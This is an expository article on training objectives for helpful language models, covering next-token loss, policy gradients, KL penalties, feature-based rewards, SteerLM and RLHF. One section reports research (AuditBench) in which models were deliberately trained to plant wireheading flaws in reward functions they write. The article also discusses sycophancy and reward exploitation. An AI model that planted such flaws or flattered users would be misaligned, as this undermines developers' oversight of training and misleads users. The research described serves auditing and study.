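# Training objectives for helpful language models, and where they part from what users value

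## Next-token prediction, rewards, and what "useful to the user" can mean

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, and it generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a usable assistant.

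Post-training needs an objective, a quantity that training raises or lowers. Helpfulness does not come as a number, so developers and researchers have turned it into one in several ways. They have scored features of the text such as its length, asked paid raters which of two responses they prefer, read users' reactions inside a product, graded responses against written criteria, and looked at how the user fares afterwards. These approaches define helpfulness differently but share most of their mathematics, which starts with next-token prediction.

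### Why predicting text does not produce help

Write the tokens of a text as $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as $\theta$. The next-token loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model given "The" and predicting the rest of "The sky is blue" one word at a time, with each word counted as one token, might assign probabilities of 0.1 to "sky", 0.5 to "is" and 0.8 to "blue". The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average, 1.07, is the loss. If training raises the probability of "sky" to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.84.

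Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, splits the expected loss into the entropy of the data and a KL divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the data's exact frequencies. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the data's, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the expected loss can't fall below the entropy. The best possible next-token predictor therefore reproduces the data's mix of continuations, with helpful and useless ones in the proportions in which people wrote them.

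*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only pretraining, gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling deadline and a note on the Gregorian calendar, all of which is plausible web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. A base model can do worse with a question than with a half-finished sentence. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because the text looks like the start of a list of questions.

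A model can learn a good way of answering and still rarely use it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in a small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained transformers, the standard network design for language models, to output the parity of a string of bits (here, the product of a list of +1s and −1s). Some training texts gave only the bits and the answer, while others showed the running product step by step before the answer. With 50 bits, no reasonable number of examples was enough for the networks to learn to answer directly, but they quickly learned to answer step by step.

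When worked texts made up a quarter of the data, the trained models wrote worked answers about a quarter of the time and got them right. They guessed the rest of the time, which gives 62.5% accuracy on sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, which takes the single most probable token at each step, the models gave bare answers and did no better than chance, even after millions of training sequences. Once worked texts passed roughly a third of the data, greedy decoding produced correct worked answers instead. The threshold is a third because the bare guesses divide evenly between +1 and −1, so worked answers only have to outweigh half of the remainder. Parity is a toy task with a checkable right answer, which most requests for advice don't have. But it shows clearly that the loss rewarded the models for matching how often people answered well and did not reward them for answering well more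 often than that.

### Demonstrations change the data and keep the loss

The simplest remedy is to change what the model imitates. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and continue training on those. Lambert notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining. Developers do mask the prompt, however, which means they leave its tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce responses rather than users' questions. They also update the model in smaller steps. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning.

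Fine-tuning works quickly. In one exercise, Lambert fine-tunes the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on No Robots, a set of around 10,000 human-written examples. The model initially rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

The model still produces likely text, but the demonstrations now set the standard for what is likely. If the demonstrators were helpful, the model picks up much of their helpfulness. But the loss doesn't account for whether one demonstration is better than another or how much an error matters. If the model gives the demonstrator's word a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the other 0.9 went to harmless synonyms or to a dangerous mistake. The training data also includes no examples of responses the model should avoid.

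### Training on a score

A different approach lets the model write a complete response, scores that response as a whole, and trains the model on the score. The model is called a policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The score is called a reward, $r(x,y)$. It may come from a person, a program that checks an answer, or a reward model, which is trained to predict some human judgement or reaction (often a choice between two responses).

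Neural networks learn by differentiation, which means computing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result and adjusting the parameters accordingly. This does not work through a sampled response, because a tiny change in the parameters either leaves a sampled token as it was or replaces it with a different one, so there is no slope to follow from the reward back through the text. If the reward is a number that a person typed in, there is also no formula to differentiate.

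The way round this is to differentiate the probabilities. The expected reward on a prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, the reward of each possible response times its probability. The rewards are fixed numbers, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, smoothly. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the whole sum becomes an average over responses that the model itself samples:

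$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. We sample some responses, score each, and change the parameters so that each response becomes more probable in proportion to its score. We don't have to differentiate the reward or the sampling.

In practice, subtracting a baseline from each score helps, because a response then gains probability only if it scores above the baseline. Lambert describes a version that uses the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. If four responses score 8, 5, 5 and 2, the top one has a baseline of 4 and gets a push of +4, the bottom one has a baseline of 6 and gets −4, and the middle two get nothing. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes estimates of it much less noisy. The simpler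 algorithms give every token in a response the same push, so a false sentence in an otherwise excellent answer gains probability along with the rest, and only many samples can correct this.

The formula is similar to next-token training. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each update is a next-token update on the model's own text, weighted by reward. Tsilivis and colleagues call the procedure guess-and-check for this reason. Conversely, *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the ordinary next-token loss as a policy gradient in which the reward is one over the current probability for the actual next token and zero for every other token. The two kinds of training therefore differ in who writes the text and where the reward comes from.

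In the parity experiment, once the researchers rewarded correct answers, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very few further sequences, because the answers with worked steps were the ones that kept being rewarded. When they switched to rewards too early in pretraining, the model sometimes failed to learn the task at all, since the method can only reinforce what the model already has some chance of writing.

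### Staying close to the reference model

Raising the reward and nothing else is risky when the reward is an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, and its weight is $\beta$:

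$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Training normally applies the reward once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at every token. The penalty for each token is the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. Lowering $\beta$ lets training optimise the reward more strongly and move the policy further from its starting point.

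This objective has an exact solution, and Fan's proof of it is short. Treat the probability of each response as an unknown, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The result is that $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

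where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for every response and then rescales so that the total is one. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

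Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one vague and one specific. The reference model gives the vague answer a probability of 0.8 and the specific answer 0.2. The vague answer earns a reward of 0 and the specific answer earns 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the vague answer keeps its weight of 0.8, since $\exp(0) = 1$, while the specific answer's weight becomes $0.2 \times \exp(2) \approx 1.48$. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the specific answer a probability of about 0.65. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises that probability to about 0.93.

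| $\beta$ | Probability of the specific answer | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

In this formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to all rewards changes nothing. Because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. This is the exact form of the limit seen in the parity experiment.

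The formula describes an ideal. Fan notes that working algorithms optimise approximations of the objective and need not reach $\pi^*$. According to Lambert, the penalty has become less common in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and many such projects have switched it off. Removing the penalty seems reasonable where the checker is nearly always right, but it is harder to justify when the reward stands for something as loose as helpfulness.

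### Proxy and target

The specific answer in the worked example may have earned its reward of 1 because it solved the user's problem, or because a rater took its many numbers for expertise. Its probability rises to 0.65 and then 0.93 either way.

We therefore distinguish the proxy, which training measures and raises, from the target, which is the benefit the proxy stands for. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known use of these methods, as governed entirely by a proxy, since it assumes that the judgements of paid labellers in a controlled setting reflect what people using the product later want. Labellers judge responses by guidelines, whereas users ask for their own purposes and have to live with the consequences of the answer. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, provided that raising it also raises the target. Over-optimisation is training past the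 point where this holds, and a smaller $\beta$ brings that point closer if the proxy has exploitable flaws.

Judging a proxy requires knowing its target, and people use "what users value" to mean at least four different things.

### Four things a user can value

Momentary approval is someone's judgement or reaction on reading a response, before anyone knows its consequences. Stated preference is what people say they want from responses in general. Hindsight judgement is the user's own evaluation after the consequences are known. Measured outcome is a change in the user's situation that another person could verify, such as a passed exam or money saved.

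Imagine a user who plans to quit their job and put their savings into starting a meal-kit subscription business, and who asks an assistant for feedback. Under the plan, each new customer costs £60 in advertising and brings in £45 of profit before cancelling. An encouraging reply praises the idea, tightens the wording and suggests a better name. A critical reply points out that the business loses £15 on every customer and proposes a small trial before the user resigns. Suppose the user gets the encouraging reply, goes ahead, and closes the business after a year with most of their savings gone. Along the way, they learn a trade and find work they like better than their old job.

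| Sense of "value" | What one would record | Reply it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on first reading | Encouraging |
| Stated preference | The user's standing request for blunt, honest criticism | Critical |
| Hindsight judgement | The user's verdict two years on: "I'm glad I tried" | Encouraging |
| Measured outcome | Savings after two years | Critical |

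Small changes to the story would change the entries. A user with children to support might look back with anger. If we measured job satisfaction instead of savings, the outcome might favour the encouraging reply. A user who has just had two other plans rejected might immediately approve of the critical reply, relieved that somebody had finally done the sums.

The split between stated preference and approval has some evidence behind it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who said that they prized an attribute did favour responses from models that others perceived as strong on it. They did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures of the same attribute. So what people say they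 want does carry information, but little about which concrete features of a text will earn their good ratings. (Some of the mismatch could lie in the text measures, which may capture the attributes badly.)

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a larger gap between what users say they want and what they choose. Users ranked urgency as the main reason they wanted help with writing, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required predicted those choices best, with a correlation of 0.597. Users ranked effort almost as high as urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06), so the main concern for anyone who designs from a questionnaire is urgency's near-zero effect.

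Such results may mean that people report their own preferences poorly and that their choices are a better guide. They may also mean that on many matters people had no settled preference to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes the second view. It draws on older consumer research suggesting that people in unfamiliar situations form preferences by reflecting on them, and that prompting people to weigh trade-offs makes their stated preferences more stable. On this view, a quick thumbs-up and a quick questionnaire have the same flaw, because both record a response before the user has finished thinking.

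An advantage of hindsight is that the user knows what happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes hindsight a formal requirement called reflective endorsement, under which an interaction is acceptable only if the person would still support it given the preferences they hold at the end. The objection to momentary evaluation is that it implicitly favours the person's earlier self over their later one. But someone has to decide when "the end" is, and the verdict on the meal-kit business could differ after six months, two years and ten years. Luck is also a problem, because sound advice can be followed by a bad result. And if people's preferences change over time, the assistant may have caused some of that change, in which case the later self is not an independent judge.

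Measured outcomes are independent of anyone's opinion of the response, but they depend heavily on what someone chooses to measure. They also need a comparison, since nobody can tell from a user's bank balance after one reply what it would have been after another. Researchers have begun to collect data on outcomes and approval together. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) varies how sycophantic an assistant is, meaning how much it flatters or endorses the user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. It tests whether people view the more sycophantic versions more favourably, and whether those versions affect what people think or produce afterwards.

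Even all four together may be incomplete. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes values, goals and preferences, and treats the comparisons used in training as preferences. It argues that a choice between two responses is evidence of what a person values, but not the same thing as the value. On measurement, Lambert writes that the way an interface displays the options can affect which one people pick, and that their preferences change with experience, whereas the mathematics of reward assumes a fixed number for each response.

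Which of the four is the target and which are proxies therefore depends on what one thinks helping someone means. A person who thinks users are the best judges of their own interests may treat approval as the target and see a developer's chosen outcome measure as paternalistic. Someone else will treat approval as a rough early sign of how things will turn out. Practical constraints also affect the choice. A user can react within seconds of a response, but the meal-kit founder's savings take two years to measure, and by then many other things have affected them.

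## Helpfulness as measurable features of the text

The simplest way to turn helpfulness into a number needs no judge. A developer lists features that separate good answers from bad ones, writes a formula for each, and adds the formulas to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}} + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k$$

Each $f_k$ measures one fault, such as repetition or excess length, and $\lambda_k$ sets the penalty per unit of that fault. If the developer wants more of a feature, such as politeness, its term gets a minus sign.

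There is a good case for scoring helpfulness by formula. The formulas usually take little compute, and the developer doesn't have to recruit raters or settle their disagreements. Anyone can read the formula and see what training will favour, which nobody can do with a reward model of billions of parameters. If a trained model turns out badly, the developer has a short list of terms to check. Where a fault has an exact definition, a program can find every instance, including those a tired rater would miss.

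### Weighting some tokens more than others

The smallest change to next-token training is to multiply each token's loss by a weight $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{\sum_t a_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t a_t}$$

Weights of 0 and 1 are routine, since masking the prompt during fine-tuning gives the user's tokens a weight of 0. Graded weights are trickier because their effect depends on what the developer applies them to.

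Weighting the training loss only by place in the text, for example by counting the final line of every worked solution three times, does not change the best possible predictor. It only affects where a model of limited size makes its errors. Weighting particular words changes the best predictor itself. Suppose that after some opening, the training texts continue with "perhaps" 10% of the time and "certainly" 90% of the time, and a developer who wants more caution gives "perhaps" a weight of 3. The loss is lowest when each word's probability is proportional to its frequency times its weight, here 0.3 to 0.9, so the probability of "perhaps" rises to 25%. Its odds triple in every context where it could appear, whether or not the matter is in doubt.

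### Lowering the probability of unwanted tokens

Token weights only adjust how much each token of human-written text counts in training, so they can't penalize a continuation that never occurs in the data. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training, which can penalize such continuations, to address the conspicuous tendency of language models of the time to fall into loops. One of the paper's models, continuing a passage about a song in several languages, alternated "Spanish" and "Italian" a few times and then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit.

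Their loss adds a penalty to the usual term at each step:

$$-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a list of unwanted tokens, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for an unwanted token is 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.9.

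In the simpler version, the list holds every word that has already occurred in the passage, except the one that comes next. This is crude because people often repeat words. In the Wikipedia articles the researchers used, 49% of words had already appeared among the preceding 128. The ordinary next-token term has to keep the penalty from suppressing normal repetition.

The other version trains on the model's own writing. The model continues a 50-word opening for 100 words, a program marks each word that belongs to a repeated sequence, and training lowers the probability of the marked words. The researchers mixed these updates with an equal number of ordinary ones and needed only 1,500 updates in all. They then measured what share of the four-word sequences in a continuation duplicated others in it. They tested both greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations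 and looks for the most probable one overall.

| Training | Repeated, greedy decoding | Repeated, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Penalty on words already in the passage | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Penalty on the model's own repeats | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The figure for text written by people was 0.6%. Using both penalties made the model only slightly worse at prediction, raising perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss) from 25.64 to 26.72. When both models wrote continuations with beam search, crowdworkers judged the doubly penalised model's more natural than the original model's 82% of the time. When the original model instead sampled from its more probable words, which requires no retraining, crowdworkers preferred the doubly penalised model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, though a small group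 of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

The models were small and the results are now dated, but they are still a fair test of the feature-based approach because the fault, repetition, was precisely defined and the loss term targeted it directly. Only repetition improved, since nothing in the loss concerned whether the sentences were true. One of the showcased continuations is nearly free of repetition, but in it a basketball player makes the All-NBA First Team in February and the shortlist for a college award in March.

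### Length, format and what can be differentiated

Training can differentiate a term directly if the term is a function of the probabilities that the model gives to fixed tokens. Token weights and unlikelihood penalties qualify, including the penalty on the model's own repeats, because training treats the words of a continuation as fixed once the model has written it. The gradient of that penalty is $P/(1-P)$ times the gradient of $\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the repeated word. The penalty therefore lowers the word's probability as a policy gradient with a negative reward would, with a strength of 9 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $P$ is 0.1. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) used reinforcement learning itself to improve generated text.

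Length and format are properties of a finished response. A typical length term subtracts from some other score $q$:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\; |y| - L)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $L$ is an allowance. With $L = 300$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, a 500-token answer loses 0.2. A token count moves in whole steps and a format check gives only a pass or a fail, so neither has a slope to follow, and both need the policy gradient. The same goes for any score of tone or politeness that a separate program gives to a sampled response.

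Developers can sometimes use a differentiable proxy for a text feature such as length. For example, they could add a loss that raises the probability of the end-of-text token after 300 tokens. This takes less compute than policy gradient training, but it trains the model to stop at 300 tokens rather than to say the same thing in fewer words. Policy gradient training can reward real concision because it scores the whole answer, but it rewards cutting a necessary warning as much as cutting padding of the same length.

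Hand-written checks of this kind are still in use, including the verifiable rewards that Lambert describes. These rewards work well for mathematics problems because a right answer is most of what the user wants, but valid formatting is only a small part of what a user wants from advice.

### Labelling text with scores and asking for high ones

A feature can also enter training as a label on the text, with no penalty at all. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from an open dataset of conversations in which people had scored each response on several attributes. They kept seven of these, converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and wrote them out as a string beginning "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They trained one model to predict the string from a prompt and response, and used it to label a further 348,600 conversations that had no scores. Then they fine-tuned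 another model to produce the response given the prompt and the string $v$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Training uses the next-token loss with a label in front of the response, so it needs no policy gradient. Bad responses are useful because they show the model what a low score looks like. In a last round, the researchers asked the model for responses of quality 9, scored them with the predictor, and trained the model again on those responses labelled with the predictor's scores. When they tested the model, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. A user who wants jokes can raise the humour score without retraining the model.

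Bayes' rule shows what asking for a 9 does. An ideal model of this kind gives a response the probability

$$P(y \mid x, v) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, y)$$

that is, the probability of the response in the training data times the probability that the labeller would give it the requested scores. Take a prompt with a vague answer at 0.8 and a specific one at 0.2, and suppose that the labeller would give a 9 to the vague answer 10% of the time and to the specific one 60% of the time. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so asking for a 9 raises the specific answer from 20% to 60%. This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the log-probability of a 9 as the reward and $\beta$ equal to 1. The model will write whatever the labeller tends to score as helpful, including any padding that the labeller mistakes for thoroughness. And since those scores go back to human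 annotators, SteerLM only partly escapes the need for raters.

A trained model also only approximates this ideal. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method does nothing explicit to make responses match the requested scores. Its revised version samples several responses from a SteerLM model and adds a KL loss that trains the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that SteerLM drifted away from the fine-tuned starting model and had very high perplexity. That result comes from a reimplementation that differed from the original in several ways, so it is weak evidence against the method.

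Developers can also put the labels into pretraining. CTRL, a 2019 model, learned from text tagged with its source, and in 2023 Korbak and colleagues marked segments of pretraining text as good or bad. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, object that a developer who picks a few labels by hand is stuck with them, since steering anything else later means training again from the start. They therefore took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands of components, many of which match a recognisable topic or style. Filtering and merging left 844 features. Their three-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, receives for each stretch of roughly 256 tokens a short list of features that are present and features that are absent. The total loss is

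$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

where the added term trains the model to predict the features of the next stretch, so that it can supply its own labels when nobody gives it any. Both terms score predictions about fixed text, and training can differentiate both.

The model learns to use a label only as far as the label improves its predictions. If half of all reviews that begin "The film was" continue with "good" and half with "bad", the best possible loss on that word is 0.69. A label marking each review as positive or negative reduces it to 0. But if the review opens with "I loved every minute", the label barely improves the prediction, so training does little to make the model use it. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced documents together during training, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next.

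Castillo and colleagues then asked for particular concepts and had a language model judge how strongly each appeared in the responses. MANCELLE-3B produced the concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that they had fine-tuned on SteerLM-style lists of the same features. The same Pythia model did better than both when it was fine-tuned instead to follow an ordinary instruction in the prompt, though the researchers were mainly interested in resisting adversarial prompts, where MANCELLE-3B had the advantage. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run. The method gives control over features on request, but someone still has to decide which features an answer should have.

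### A term trains the feature it measures

Suppose a developer scores each answer by its relevance plus $w$ times its positive tone. A user asks whether 91 is a prime number. Answer A is "No, 91 is 7 × 13." Answer B is "Great question! Yes, 91 is prime, and well done for wondering!" A program that measures relevance by overlap with the topic might give A 0.90 and B 0.85, since both are about whether 91 is prime. Their tone scores are 0.2 and 0.9.

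$$\text{A: } 0.90 + 0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.85 + 0.9w$$

B wins once $0.7w$ exceeds 0.05, or when $w$ is above about 0.07. A developer might well consider a weight of 0.1 small, but it is enough for B to win. Lowering $w$ would fix this case, but in another pair the relevance scores could differ by only 0.02, and the threshold would drop to about 0.03. When two answers tie on relevance, any positive $w$ makes the one with the higher tone score win.

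The model could learn to write an answer, C, that is both correct and cheerful. C would score 0.90 and 0.9 and beat both A and B. How much this helps depends on how likely the reference model is to write C. As an example, we can apply the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ to a reference model that gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1.

| | A: correct, plain | B: wrong, cheerful | C: correct, cheerful | Correct in total |
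|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Trained with $w = 0$ | 68% | 21% | 11% | 79% |
| Trained with $w = 0.3$ | 21% | 51% | 28% | 49% |

The tone term makes both cheerful answers more probable, and B gains more in absolute terms because it was more common at the start. Only a 0.05 gap in the relevance score favours a correct answer, and that score was never designed to measure correctness. With a much smaller $\beta$, training would eventually settle on C, but only where the model can work out the right answer.

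A term in the training objective trains the feature it measures, and it helps the user only to the extent that the feature correlates with the user's benefit in the answers the model produces. The mismatch between stated priorities and text measures in the PRISM data suggests that defining the feature better is hard.

These objections don't apply to the repetition penalty, because the feature it measures is nearly the same thing as the fault. People almost never repeat four-word sequences within a hundred words of an encyclopedia article, so penalising such repetition rarely discourages good text. The same reasoning supports penalties for broken code formatting or an answer in the wrong language. Even these penalties don't suit every kind of text. Song choruses and legal boilerplate repeat for good reason, and Welleck and colleagues criticise an older remedy, which blocked repeated sequences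 outright during generation, for removing repetition that occurs naturally in human text. A cheerful tone is a much worse feature to train on, because it appears in some good answers and many bad ones.

### Reward functions written by a model

A developer may also ask a language model to write the scoring formula, and the model could add a bad term that nobody chose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools for finding hidden behaviours, using 14 such behaviours trained into 56 models. One of them, "reward wireheading", is a version of this problem, in which the model introduces wireheading vulnerabilities when writing reward functions. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement process instead of optimising the task. A reward function with such a vulnerability lets a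 policy score well without doing what the developer wanted. A model could build one in by offering the composite score above as a measure of helpfulness, and a reviewer could easily overlook a small bonus for warmth.

The researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way. For some, they instructed a version of Claude to play a fictional assistant with the behaviour, collected 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones, and fine-tuned on the assistant's messages alone. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing the assistant's behaviour. The models therefore show that training can produce a model that writes faulty reward functions, but not how often an ordinary model writes one. A developer can at least inspect such a function before using it, by reading its terms and testing it on a few wrong but cheerful answers.

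## Helpfulness as what trained raters prefer

Nobody knows how to write a formula for most of what makes an answer helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements instead. Its proponents think that a person who reads two answers to the same request can usually tell which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues expect RLHF to have the greatest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

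Comparing answers also takes less skill than writing them. Many people who couldn't write a clear explanation of a tax rule could still pick the clearer of two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each comparison also includes a worse response, which demonstrations lack.

Proponents disagree about how much to tell the raters. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of vetting. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Guidelines are meant to make ratings consistent, because two raters who weigh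 brevity against completeness differently will reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses unless somebody tells them how to make the trade-off.

### Turning choices into scores

A pile of choices is not yet a reward that training can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the two scores:

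$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The scores are unknown, so a reward model has to learn them from the choices. Call the response that the rater chose $y_w$ and the one they rejected $y_l$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging and flipping the sign gives a loss:

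$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training widens the gap in favor of the chosen response, and the size of the gradient with respect to that gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the pairs it currently gets wrong.

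This loss depends only on the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores doesn't change it, so scores can't be compared across prompts. When 70% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, whether the other 30% want something different or everyone found it a close call. The model also assumes that answers fall into a single order. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gaps add up and the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C, though the real share may differ.

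### InstructGPT

Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, then to narrow language tasks such as summarisation. With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making of GPT-3.

The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's web interface. The team first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

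For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so this method collects many comparisons with little effort. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with six billion parameters. The researchers replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

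The researchers then optimised the policy on 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. The reward model scored each response, and a KL penalty kept the policy near the fine-tuned model. The final version added one more term to this objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

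This is next-token training on the original pretraining text, with weight $\gamma$. The researchers added it because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard tests, including translating from French and answering questions about a passage. They called this loss an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use less aligned models. Raising $\beta$ to strengthen the KL penalty cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on two of the question-answering tests. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, probably because the penalty only compares the models on responses to customers' prompts, while the extra term trains directly on other kinds of text. The model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

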